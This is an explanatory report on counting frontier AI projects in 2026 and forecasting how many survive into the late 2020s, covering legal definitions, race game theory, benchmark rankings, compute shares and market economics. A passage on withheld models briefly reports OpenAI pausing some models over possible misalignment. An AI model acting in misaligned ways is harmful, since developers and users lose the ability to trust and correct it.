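# How many frontier AI projects will matter in the late 2020s, and how three to six competitors change an AI race compared with two

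## What counts as a frontier AI project, and when does one matter?

A frontier AI project is an organisation, a merged group of organisations or a state-run effort that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of its time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Few organisations can train them, because training requires large numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and scarce research staff. At the end of 2026 several companies in the United States and China fit this description, but much of the theory about how they will behave describes a race between two. How misleading that simplification is depends on how many projects are left in the late 2020s, and on whether three to six would differ from two in how careful they are, how fast they go, whether they can agree to slow down and what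 they share.

California and the White House define frontier models differently. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on transparency for AI developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such models that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its cyber capabilities. The order does not mention training compute.

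Neither definition is very useful for counting competitors, because a fixed number of operations gets easier to reach as chips improve, so projects far behind the best models will cross it. California foresaw this, and its Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definition still identifies developers at the frontier.

### What a race is, and why speed competes with safety

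*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a technological race as a competition in which the first company to develop the technology gets the largest reward, the second a smaller one, and the third a smaller one still. The first company can benefit by keeping its methods secret, tying customers to its product, or buying up scarce chips, data and talent before others do. In what the paper calls a perpetual race, which has no finishing line, companies compete to stay ahead, and a small lead gives them a constant reason to hurry. The pressure to rush is weaker in the many markets where latecomers do better because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes.

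Safety effort is the time, compute and staff that a project spends on making a model less likely to cause harm. It includes testing, research into why models misbehave, and a willingness to delay or abandon a release. Most of these resources could instead go towards a more capable model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental work.

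Labs also use these chips to serve customers, which complicates this. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits a lab's compute between customers, capability research and safety research. In his illustrative baseline, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. When the labs in his model speed up, they take the extra compute from the customers' share and keep the safety share at 5 percent. The danger still rises, because safety knowledge builds up over time and a lab that arrives sooner has had less time to learn. So a project can race without cutting the share of compute it gives to safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race will both shorten the time for safety work and divert resources from it.

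Responsible development conflicts only partly with staying competitive. Askell and colleagues assume just that money spent on responsible development adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. A model that reliably does what its developers intend is also easier to sell.

### Three tests of whether a project matters

Under an *arrival test*, a project matters if it could be the first to reach a stated capability, such as an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. Whether projects behind the leader pass this test depends on the gap, meaning how far the leader is ahead of the next project in capability or in months, and on how soon the leader will reach that capability.

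Under a *disaster test*, a project matters if it could cause a catastrophe by itself, even if it is far behind the lead. A California law includes the finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

Under a *response test*, a project matters if the leader changes its plans because of it. For example, Anthropic, one of the leading labs and the maker of the Claude models, decided in February 2026 to drop a pledge to pause if capability far outran safety research. Semafor covered the decision in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, includes commitments meant for when the company can be confident that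 other relevant developers are doing the same.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old policy already had an escape clause, so its promises were conditional in principle. The new policy changed the starting point, so Anthropic now begins with a lower level of protection and raises it if other companies raise theirs, or if Anthropic has a clear lead. A written policy that depends on competitors' behaviour is about as direct as evidence for the response test gets, although a company may find it convenient to blame rivals when it drops a burdensome promise.

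The tests can give different counts for the same industry. Suppose an industry has five projects, and the leader, A, expects to automate AI research in about a year.

| Project | Could arrive first | Could cause a disaster alone | Affects the leader's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | yes | yes | counts as leader |
| B, three months behind | yes | yes | yes |
| C, fourteen months behind, weak safeguards | no | yes | no |
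| D, fourteen months behind, poor security against theft | no | yes | no |
| E, state-run, two years behind, building huge data centres | no | no | yes |
| **Count** | **2** | **4** | **3** |

Someone worried about who will control the first such system sees a race between two projects here, while someone worried about accidents or stolen models sees four projects to watch. A's managers think about B every day and about E whenever they plan more than a year ahead. All three views are valid. For strategy, the count that matters is N, the number of frontier projects whose choices affect what the others do. To find N, the response test is applied to every project, not only to the leader.

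Formal models include these tests, often with little comment. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, assumes that only the winning team can cause a disaster, so the losers matter only through the pressure they put on the winner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) ties the danger to whichever of two firms is more capable at the time. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab, and it wipes out what every lab stood to gain. Adding a weak and careless project would do little harm in the first two models but could do a lot in the third.

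### Counting by size

A simple count gives the largest and smallest projects equal weight. Economists who study market concentration often use the effective number instead, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each project's share of some resource. If four projects have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the compute, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.30, so the effective number is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3. Four equal projects would give exactly 4. Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give about 1.9, so four projects can be more concentrated than two equal ones.

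The effective number is designed to give small projects little weight. Removing the 10 percent project from the first example and rescaling the other three shares to sum to one lowers it only from 3.3 to 2.8. That weighting makes sense if compute decides who arrives first, but it works poorly for the disaster test, because a project with a tenth of the compute may have much more than a tenth of the accidents.

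### Three ways for the number to rise

A third project "joining" a race between two can mean three different things. Suppose the two projects have 100 units of compute each. With *entry*, a newcomer brings 100 units of its own, raising the industry's total to 300. With *splitting*, three projects share the original 200 units, about 67 each, as might happen if a regulator broke up a large lab. A merger is the reverse. With *catching up*, a third project that already had 100 units goes from two years behind the leaders to within three months of them, perhaps by learning from their published work. The leaders then have a new rival, although the industry's total compute hasn't changed.

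Measured by compute, the effective number of projects is 3 at the end of all three stories, so it can't distinguish them. The stories can be distinguished in theory, and they lead to different results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. In the same model, giving each firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner, but the risk once it arrives may rise or fall. Gan studies entry, and states that the added labs keep their own compute rather than dividing a fixed industry stock.

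A model of entry must also specify whether a new lab adds danger of its own. In his main version, Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share, so an extra lab changes only incentives. In a variant, every lab carries a fixed hazard, so more labs mean more places for something to go wrong. A claim that "more competitors make the race riskier" could rest on any of these set-ups, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

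### Slowing or racing, with two players

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no project gains by changing its own choice alone. It can be a bad outcome, or one that nobody wanted. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach one gradually, as each repeatedly cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, until no team would gain from cutting further.

The simplest case has two projects, each of which can slow down or race. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

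| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it has become a common way to describe the industry, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

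The conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs, which depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose racing ahead alone is risky enough to be worth 2.5 instead of 4. A project now prefers to slow if it expects its rival to slow, and to race if it expects its rival to race. There are then two equilibria, and which one results depends on whether the projects trust each other. If disaster is also so likely when both race that each gets only 0.5, slowing is better whatever the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a much richer model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. They compare two patterns of play, racing and restraint. Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only restraint is when it is high.

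*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a table like the one above and disputes it. One of its objections is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. An equilibrium analysis holds B's choice fixed while A decides. But if A's decision influences B's, A is comparing 3 (both slow) with 2 (both race), and slowing looks much better. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly rivals observe and respond to each other.

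A project may also race towards something it expects to be bad. Dziuda, an economist who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, told her university's policy school that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

If each project has two options, the payoff table has 8 cells with three projects and 64 with six. This is one reason so much work considers only two projects. Experiments often do the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, participants chose between safe and unsafe development in pairs.

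### Companies, countries and everyone else

Five companies in two countries can be counted as a race of five or a race of two, depending on whether the companies or the countries determine how fast development goes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies the racers as, presumably, the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh have profit-maximising firms in mind but think their results might also apply to the two countries. Competition between countries can also affect competition between companies. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers feared a US-only slowdown would give China the lead, so a lab would still have had a reason to keep going even if every domestic rival had agreed to slow down.

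A more basic objection is that single firms are the wrong thing to count. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises *AI 2027*, a written scenario in which the executives of one leading lab make nearly all the important decisions. The essay argues that such a lab would need constant new capital and vast computing capacity, and that the suppliers of both would have a say in its decisions. It claims that Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI, after the board removed him, depended on Microsoft's support. A lab that builds its own data centres to escape one partner takes on others, such as the investor SoftBank and the chipmaker TSMC. It must also earn money through many other firms that adapt its models for businesses, and serving those customers leaves less computing capacity for research.

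One commenter replied that ChatGPT had needed only a well-funded start-up with good researchers, and that superintelligence might come from swarms of existing AIs rather than ever larger data centres. By the essay's own account, the economic constraints stop applying once superintelligence exists.

The objection seems to weaken the effective number more than the count. Three labs that rent from one cloud provider have separate research plans, but their compute shares overstate their independence, because the provider could put pressure on all three at once. Each lab still mostly decides for itself whether to train the next model or wait. Outside interests also don't all favour caution. According to the essay, labs must grow rapidly to justify their valuations, and an investor who needs that growth may be as impatient as any rival.

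## How many frontier projects are there at the end of 2026?

### From two leaders to several

OpenAI and Google were the only companies with cutting-edge AI in the year that ChatGPT became popular, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Race Has Gotten Crowded* (2025), which summarises coverage of Stanford University's annual AI Index. By 2025 the two were still level, but Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were catching up. On one widely used benchmark, the model closest to OpenAI's and Google's was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

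The number of leaders hasn't risen smoothly since then. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. In January 2026 OpenAI led with 50 points, followed by Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, The Decoder reported. In early June, on a revised version of the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50. By mid-July six labs did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The four additions were Meta, SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) and two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Meta had rejoined the race only in April, with its first new model in a year, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). For most of the period since late 2022, one or two labs at a time had held the top of the index, *Four frontier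 launches in eight days* adds.

Google was not among the six. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among labs, behind Moonshot and Z.AI. Google still hadn't released the flagship model its chief executive had promised for June, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described industry insiders wondering whether the company could catch up at all. On September 30 Google released Gemini 4 Argon, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it was back in the top three. A count of the leaders based on public scores in early September would have left out a company that was among them four weeks later.

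### The field in late 2026

The table gives each lab's best score on two dates. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between the two dates, so scores can be compared within a column but not across a row. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and "or less" marks an upper limit inferred from the published ranking.

| Project | Country | July 17 | October 27 | A recent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
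| Anthropic | US | 60 | 58 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | US | 59 | 57 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | US | 50 or less | 50 | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Meta | US | 51 | 50 or less | Muse Wonder |
| SpaceXAI | US | 54 | 50 or less | Grok 4.7 |
| Moonshot AI | China | 57 | 46 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.AI | China | 51 | 46 or less | GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | 50 or less | 46 or less | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Alibaba | China | 50 or less | 50 or less | Qwen3.8 |

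In October Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models between them, and Google was seven points behind OpenAI. But in mid-November Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second, ahead of every OpenAI model. OpenAI retook second place within days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google therefore looks like a full member of the leading group, even though its public models were well behind for much of the year.

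Meta and SpaceXAI are harder to classify. On September 2, the best generally available models from Meta, SpaceXAI and OpenAI all scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, five points behind Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Meta had gained eight points since July. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, and on September 7 OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 53 on a newer version of the index, while Meta scored 48. Meta and SpaceXAI can evidently get close to the leaders, but neither has yet stayed close through a round of releases.

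The Chinese labs lost more ground on the index. Moonshot was three points behind the best model in July and twelve behind in October. Some of the change may come from the test. Developers cannot see the questions or answers for 60 percent of the October index, which makes it harder to score well by training on similar material. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released several stronger models in the meantime, and the published scores don't separate the two causes.

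The table also leaves out some Chinese developers. The consulting firm BCG (2026) lists ByteDance, MiniMax and Xiaomi alongside the four above. Most of these companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. According to BCG, the companies build directly on each other's weights and designs, so they are less independent than they appear on a list.

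In October, the French company Mistral released the best model from outside the United States and China. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, released a small model in November that scored 20. A small model is weak evidence of what a company could do at full scale, but so far neither company is near the top.

### How many months behind?

For understanding a race, a lead measured in time is more useful than one measured in index points. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Every model at the frontier of this index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

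Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. But it also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points takes almost seven months, while gaining them in four would require a rate of 24 points a year. Either the leaders sped up in 2026 or the estimated lag depends a lot on how it is measured, or possibly both.

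The method used to measure a lab's lag can change the result. Labs release models every few months, so a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. The blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the frontier reached 44 points in January and 50 in April, and a trailing lab reaches 46 in October. Compared with the January model, which it beats, the lab is nine months behind, which overstates the lag. Compared with the April model, which it hasn't matched, it is six months behind, which understates the lag. A straight line between the two frontier scores reaches 46 in February, which gives a lag of eight months. The blogger prefers this kind of smoothing, and it seems the least arbitrary of the three, though it assumes steady progress between releases.

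The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older, and concluded that China was falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* counters that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, and suggests that the centre may have a political agenda. Eight months is still within Epoch's historical range. Most of this evidence is consistent with the best Chinese labs being four to eight months behind, although the October scores suggest that the lag may have grown.

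### Forty-seven developers, or eight

Other counts are much larger. In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453. These figures show that many more organisations can now build a useful language model, but nearly all of them could close without Anthropic or OpenAI changing its plans.

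The OECD also counts the developers at what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, and that number rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A model is on this frontier if no other model offers the same quality for less money. Suppose one model scores 50 and costs $10 for a given amount of use, a second scores 45 and costs $1, and a third scores 44 and costs $2. The first two are on the frontier, but the third is not, because the second is both better and cheaper. A lab can therefore reach the frontier with a modest model if its price is low enough. In Artificial Analysis's September ranking, Z.AI was only sixth in capability but was one of four labs on a similar frontier of capability and cost, while SpaceXAI, which was fourth in capability, was not on it.

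For customers, the OECD's count of eight is probably the better guide to competition. Low-priced rivals also affect the race indirectly, by reducing the revenue that leaders can spend on their next models. But the count doesn't measure who could be first to a new capability. The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, despite the frequent changes at its frontier.

### Shares of compute

An effective number is hard to calculate because good figures on compute are scarce. BCG states that internationally comparable data on AI computing capacity are not public, so it uses figures for data centres of all kinds. At the end of 2025, the United States had more than 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity and China had 31. BCG also cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View, based on stocks of advanced chips, that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China.

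With the two countries as the competitors, the data centre figures give an effective number of 1.9, close to an even race. The chip estimate gives 1.2, close to having one competitor. The chip estimate is more relevant to training frontier models, because much of a country's data centre capacity is used for other work.

Each company's share of compute is harder still to estimate, partly because owners and users differ. OpenAI now leans towards leasing capacity from others, so a list of data centre owners would greatly understate what it has. The national estimate can still be used to calculate an upper limit on the effective number of projects. Suppose the five American and four Chinese projects in the table split their compute in the same ratio as the countries, eight to one. The effective number is highest, at 6.2, if the projects within each country have equal shares. If the American part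 is instead split 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, an invented but plausible division, the effective number is 4.4. In either case the four Chinese labs together add little to the total, although they do much better on capability tests than their share of compute would suggest.

### Models that the public cannot use

Public rankings cover what companies have chosen to release or show to testers. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of its Claude Mythos model so that the US government and selected companies could prepare for its hacking ability. A version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, came out in June. Days later, according to BCG, Anthropic suspended it for all customers because of an export control order. In mid-June Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on one of its main tests, with a note that nobody could use it.

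OpenAI has held models back as well. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler wrote in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), that both companies had withheld models or were still withholding them, and that OpenAI was pausing development of some while it worked through possible misalignment. Holding models back makes the public gap between leaders and followers smaller than the real one. A follower that has released its best model can match a leader's released model and still be far behind the one the leader uses internally.

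Rankings can also understate a lab's strength, as Google's did in early September, when its next large model was weeks from release. The arrival test depends on internal models, since a lab can use them to speed up its own research without selling them to anyone. Outsiders have to guess how good these models are from release dates, company statements and leaks. A lead of one or two points on a public index is very weak evidence of which lab is ahead internally.

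Benchmarks also have faults. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used tests that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2 to 42 percent. It also cites research suggesting that success on Arena, a popular leaderboard, may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

### A count under each test

| Test | Probably pass | Borderline | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
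| Could arrive first | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Meta, SpaceXAI | 3 to 5 |
| Could cause a disaster alone | all nine projects in the earlier table | ByteDance, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Mistral | 9 to 13 |
| Affects the others' plans | the five US companies, and the Chinese labs as a group | Microsoft, Amazon | about 6 |

The arrival count assumes that the capability is about a year away. In that time, a lab four to eight months behind could catch up only if the leaders stalled or it made an unexpected breakthrough. If the capability is five years away, Moonshot and several others belong on the list, because the ranking of labs changed several times in 2026 alone.

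The number of projects that could cause a disaster depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic thought a model was dangerous enough to delay its release. Labs that trail by four to eight months would reach a similar general level between August and December, so the count includes the four leading Chinese labs. This argument is rough because a lab's model can match a rival's average score without matching its hacking skill. DeepSeek and Alibaba are the least certain of the nine.

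The response test has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI replaced its GPT-6 Sol model after seven days, one day after a new Anthropic model had reached second place on the index. The timing suggests a reaction, though OpenAI may have planned the replacement long before. The table counts the Chinese labs as one rival because the American fear of losing the lead to China doesn't depend on whether Moonshot or Z.AI is stronger this month. The four Chinese labs also compete with one another, and counting them separately raises N to nine.

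Microsoft and Amazon both have teams working on frontier models, but their chief executives have said they are comfortable with others leading. Siegler points out that this is easier to say when each company is a large investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI. For now they influence the leaders mostly as shareholders and suppliers of computing power rather than as rivals. Either could afford to become a rival if it stopped trusting the labs it depends on.

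## What will decide how many are left by the late 2020s?

Besides Microsoft and Amazon, few companies could afford to start a frontier project now, and some existing projects may struggle to pay for their next few models. How many remain in the late 2020s depends mainly on whether the cost of each new model grows faster than the money that customers, parent companies, investors and governments will provide.

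### Training costs and revenue

The hardware for the largest training run cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025, after roughly tripling every year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In the central projection, the cost grows about 2.3 times a year and reaches $200 billion in 2030. The projected growth is slower partly because the researchers lowered the 2030 figure from $300 billion after finding that their original projection required too much electricity.

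Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the effect on a lab's accounts to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In his simplified example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a lifetime profit of $2 billion. But in that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so the company loses $7 billion even though each model is profitable.

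Epoch AI observed in 2025 that AI revenue was growing about as fast as training costs. A lab whose revenue grows more slowly than its training costs needs a bigger subsidy for each generation of models, and even very fast growth may not be enough. The bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion of funding if its yearly revenue rose above $200 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2025).

A lab with an excellent model could also fail by misjudging demand, because it has to order computing capacity before it knows what customers will buy. Amodei told Patel that a lab that orders too little has none left for research, and a lab that orders too much loses money. He has warned that a small error in forecasting demand could ruin his company, according to Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026).

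### How many firms the market can support

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) sets out the economic case for expecting few frontier AI labs to survive. Training a model is very expensive, adapting it to a particular use costs less, and answering one more request costs very little, so the lab with the most customers has the lowest average cost (economies of scale). One model can also write code, edit text and plan holidays, so a single training run serves many industries. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size supports fewer firms. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra think it unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

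How many firms are left depends heavily on how they compete. If models are interchangeable and firms undercut each other, prices fall to the cost of serving a request and nobody earns back the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to this. Amodei expects a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to sell, given what the others sell, and all keep some profit.

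The textbook version of Cournot's model gives a rough idea of how many firms a market can support. With N identical firms and a straight-line demand curve, each firm's profit before fixed costs is proportional to M/(N+1)², where M is the size of the market. Each firm also has a fixed cost F, which is mostly training. If we choose units that make the constant of proportionality one, the market supports N firms as long as M/F is at least (N+1)². Two firms need a ratio of 9, three need 16 and six need 49.

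Suppose the market can just support six firms, and then doubles every year while training costs triple. The ratio of market size to training cost falls by a third each year, from 49 to about 33, 22 and 15, which is enough for four firms after one year, three after two and two after three. If the market also triples each year, all six survive. The example ignores subsidies, and real labs can respond to high costs by training smaller models, but it shows that costs growing modestly faster than the market could eliminate most of the firms before 2030.

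More than one firm could still be left. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many entrants lost money for years until a few dominant ones remained. But those platforms had strong network effects, with each user making the service more valuable to the others, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Amodei similarly argues that network effects produce monopolies like Facebook, while high entry costs produce small groups of competitors, as in cloud computing.

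Some labs have already dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising training costs were an important reason.

### Chips, power and automated research

A project with enough money may still be unable to get the chips and electricity it needs. Epoch AI expected AI data centres worldwide to have about 100 gigawatts of power in 2030, with about half of that going to training in its central projection. In the same projection, all of a year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest run. At most about five runs could therefore be that large, and fewer if some of the compute goes to smaller models. The factor of five comes from past patterns, not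 a physical limit, but it is hard to reconcile with ten equally large projects.

New companies are well short of this scale. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, looks at six well-funded start-ups that aim to build AGI. Its median forecast for the best-supplied of them, Thinking Machines, is 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028. OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme is heading towards ten gigawatts.

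AI that speeds up AI research could concentrate the field much faster than costs do. A lab with better internal models makes quicker progress on its next model, which helps it build the one after. Korinek and Vipra argue that the leader could keep pulling away, possibly to a monopoly, as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly.

Amodei raised the opposite possibility with Patel. If AI models can build other AI models, the ability to make them might spread through the whole economy, leaving nobody with a lasting advantage. He places this long after the first very powerful systems, so the field could concentrate first and spread out later. How long the concentrated period lasts would then depend a lot on whether the leaders sell the models that do their research or keep them in-house.

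### What keeps more projects alive

A project with a rich parent company can survive years of losses. Google and Meta can pay for frontier models out of advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI can't. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. But a parent's support has limits. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that large technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half as much in cash.

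Investors also keep several labs going by backing many of them at once. The blogger tmychow points out in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that Sequoia Capital has put money into OpenAI, xAI and at least three smaller labs. Such investors may expect several labs to win, or may not know which one will. Either way, several labs share money that a more confident investor would have given to one. A lab funded this way can become competitive quickly. xAI had a model in the top three on a popular leaderboard 17 months after it was founded.

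Followers can also catch up for less than the leaders spent. They can start from open-weight models that somebody else has paid for. They can also train their own models on the answers of a rival's stronger model (distillation), although this works poorly if the leaders don't release their best models. Followers that catch up cheaply don't necessarily raise the number of projects at the very top. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from CNAS, a think tank on US security policy, treats the future market share of "good enough" models as a major uncertainty. If these models take most of the market, the leaders will have less revenue for their next training run, and M in the earlier example will shrink.

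Knowledge also spreads when people change employers. According to Korinek and Vipra, entrants often have to pay extra to hire from the market leaders, because the skills take years to acquire. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. A lab can also lose most of its staff this way, as Inflection did.

Governments may keep a project going for reasons unrelated to profit. The United Kingdom's Sovereign AI fund invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up founded by the researcher David Silver, before it had a product. China has supported its chip industry through a series of state funds, the latest of which Korinek and Vipra put at $47.5 billion. China seems unlikely to let all its leading developers drop out of the race because they are unprofitable, but state support wouldn't guarantee them enough chips to keep up.

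### Why a count of models is not a count of projects

The most detailed projections count models. Epoch AI first estimates the compute of the largest training run each year by multiplying spending on hardware, computation per dollar and the length of the run. It then projects the total number of notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited or historically important. Next it distributes those models by training compute, using the pattern since 2010, adjusted to fit an assumed number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally it draws samples from this distribution and counts the models above a threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in California's law.

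| Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 | Hardware for the largest run | Models above 10^26 operations | Models near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 56 |

Epoch AI tested the method on past years. Its projections for 2024 were off by an average of five models across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019.

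The number of AI models above a fixed training-compute threshold rises quickly, while the number near the frontier grows much more slowly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which starts from the world's total stock of AI compute, projects 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. It projects that the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run will stay at about 15 a year.

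Even 11 or 15 models a year could come from a handful of projects, since one lab can train several. Epoch AI leaves forecasting the number of developers to future work. In its conservative scenario, one or two developers keep investing at the top level and three models a year are near the frontier, which works out to between 1.5 and 3 models per developer. At the same rate, the 11 models in the median scenario would come from about four to seven developers, and the 56 in the aggressive scenario from 19 to 37. These figures probably overstate the number of competitors, because they would include a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute.

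### Four futures for the market

Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) describes four possible markets, based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The counts in the last column are inferred from his descriptions and are not his own.

| Future | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big AI | no | high | 2 to 4 |
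| Brent Crude AI | yes | high | 2 to 5 |
| Specialized Frontiers | only for general use | low | above 6 in total, perhaps 1 to 3 per field |
| Generic AI | yes | low | well above 6 |

In the Big AI scenario, larger models keep getting better, and each generation needs more compute, capital and private data. Gahntz thinks only this scenario, of the four, justifies the current valuations of frontier labs. The few survivors would earn high profits, which they could spend on staying ahead.

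In Brent Crude AI, named after a grade of oil, models are as interchangeable as barrels of crude, but only a company the size of Exxon can produce them. Interchangeability makes it easier for labs to catch up but harder to recover their costs, so its net effect on the number of frontier projects is unclear. It probably affects which labs survive, since one that depends on selling access to its models would do worse than one whose parent company also sells cloud computing or advertising.

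In the Generic AI scenario, the market resembles the one for medicines whose patents have expired. Training gets cheap, many companies reach the frontier, and most of the profit goes to firms that build products on top of the models. In the Specialized Frontiers scenario, general-purpose models are also largely interchangeable, but private data gives some firms a lasting lead in particular fields. Dozens of companies might then be at the frontier of some field while only one or two were ahead in automating AI research, so N would be small for a race towards that capability.

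The need for capital therefore affects the number of projects more than interchangeability does. Spending on the largest training runs has grown for about fifteen years, and both low-capital futures are possible only if such spending stops mattering. A new training method could bring that about by 2029, but the high-capital futures look more likely for the rest of the decade.

### Would a bust leave fewer projects?

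Companies can keep building expensive models only if investors keep paying for them. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, describes companies investing trillions of dollars on the basis of tens of billions in revenue. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those that hit the American railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

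The railroads went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and construction spending peaked at almost 5 percent of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). The industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. This history supports Wheeler's prediction of consolidation, but it is weak evidence for a collapse to two projects by 2029, because the railroads took about three decades to consolidate and still left seven groups.

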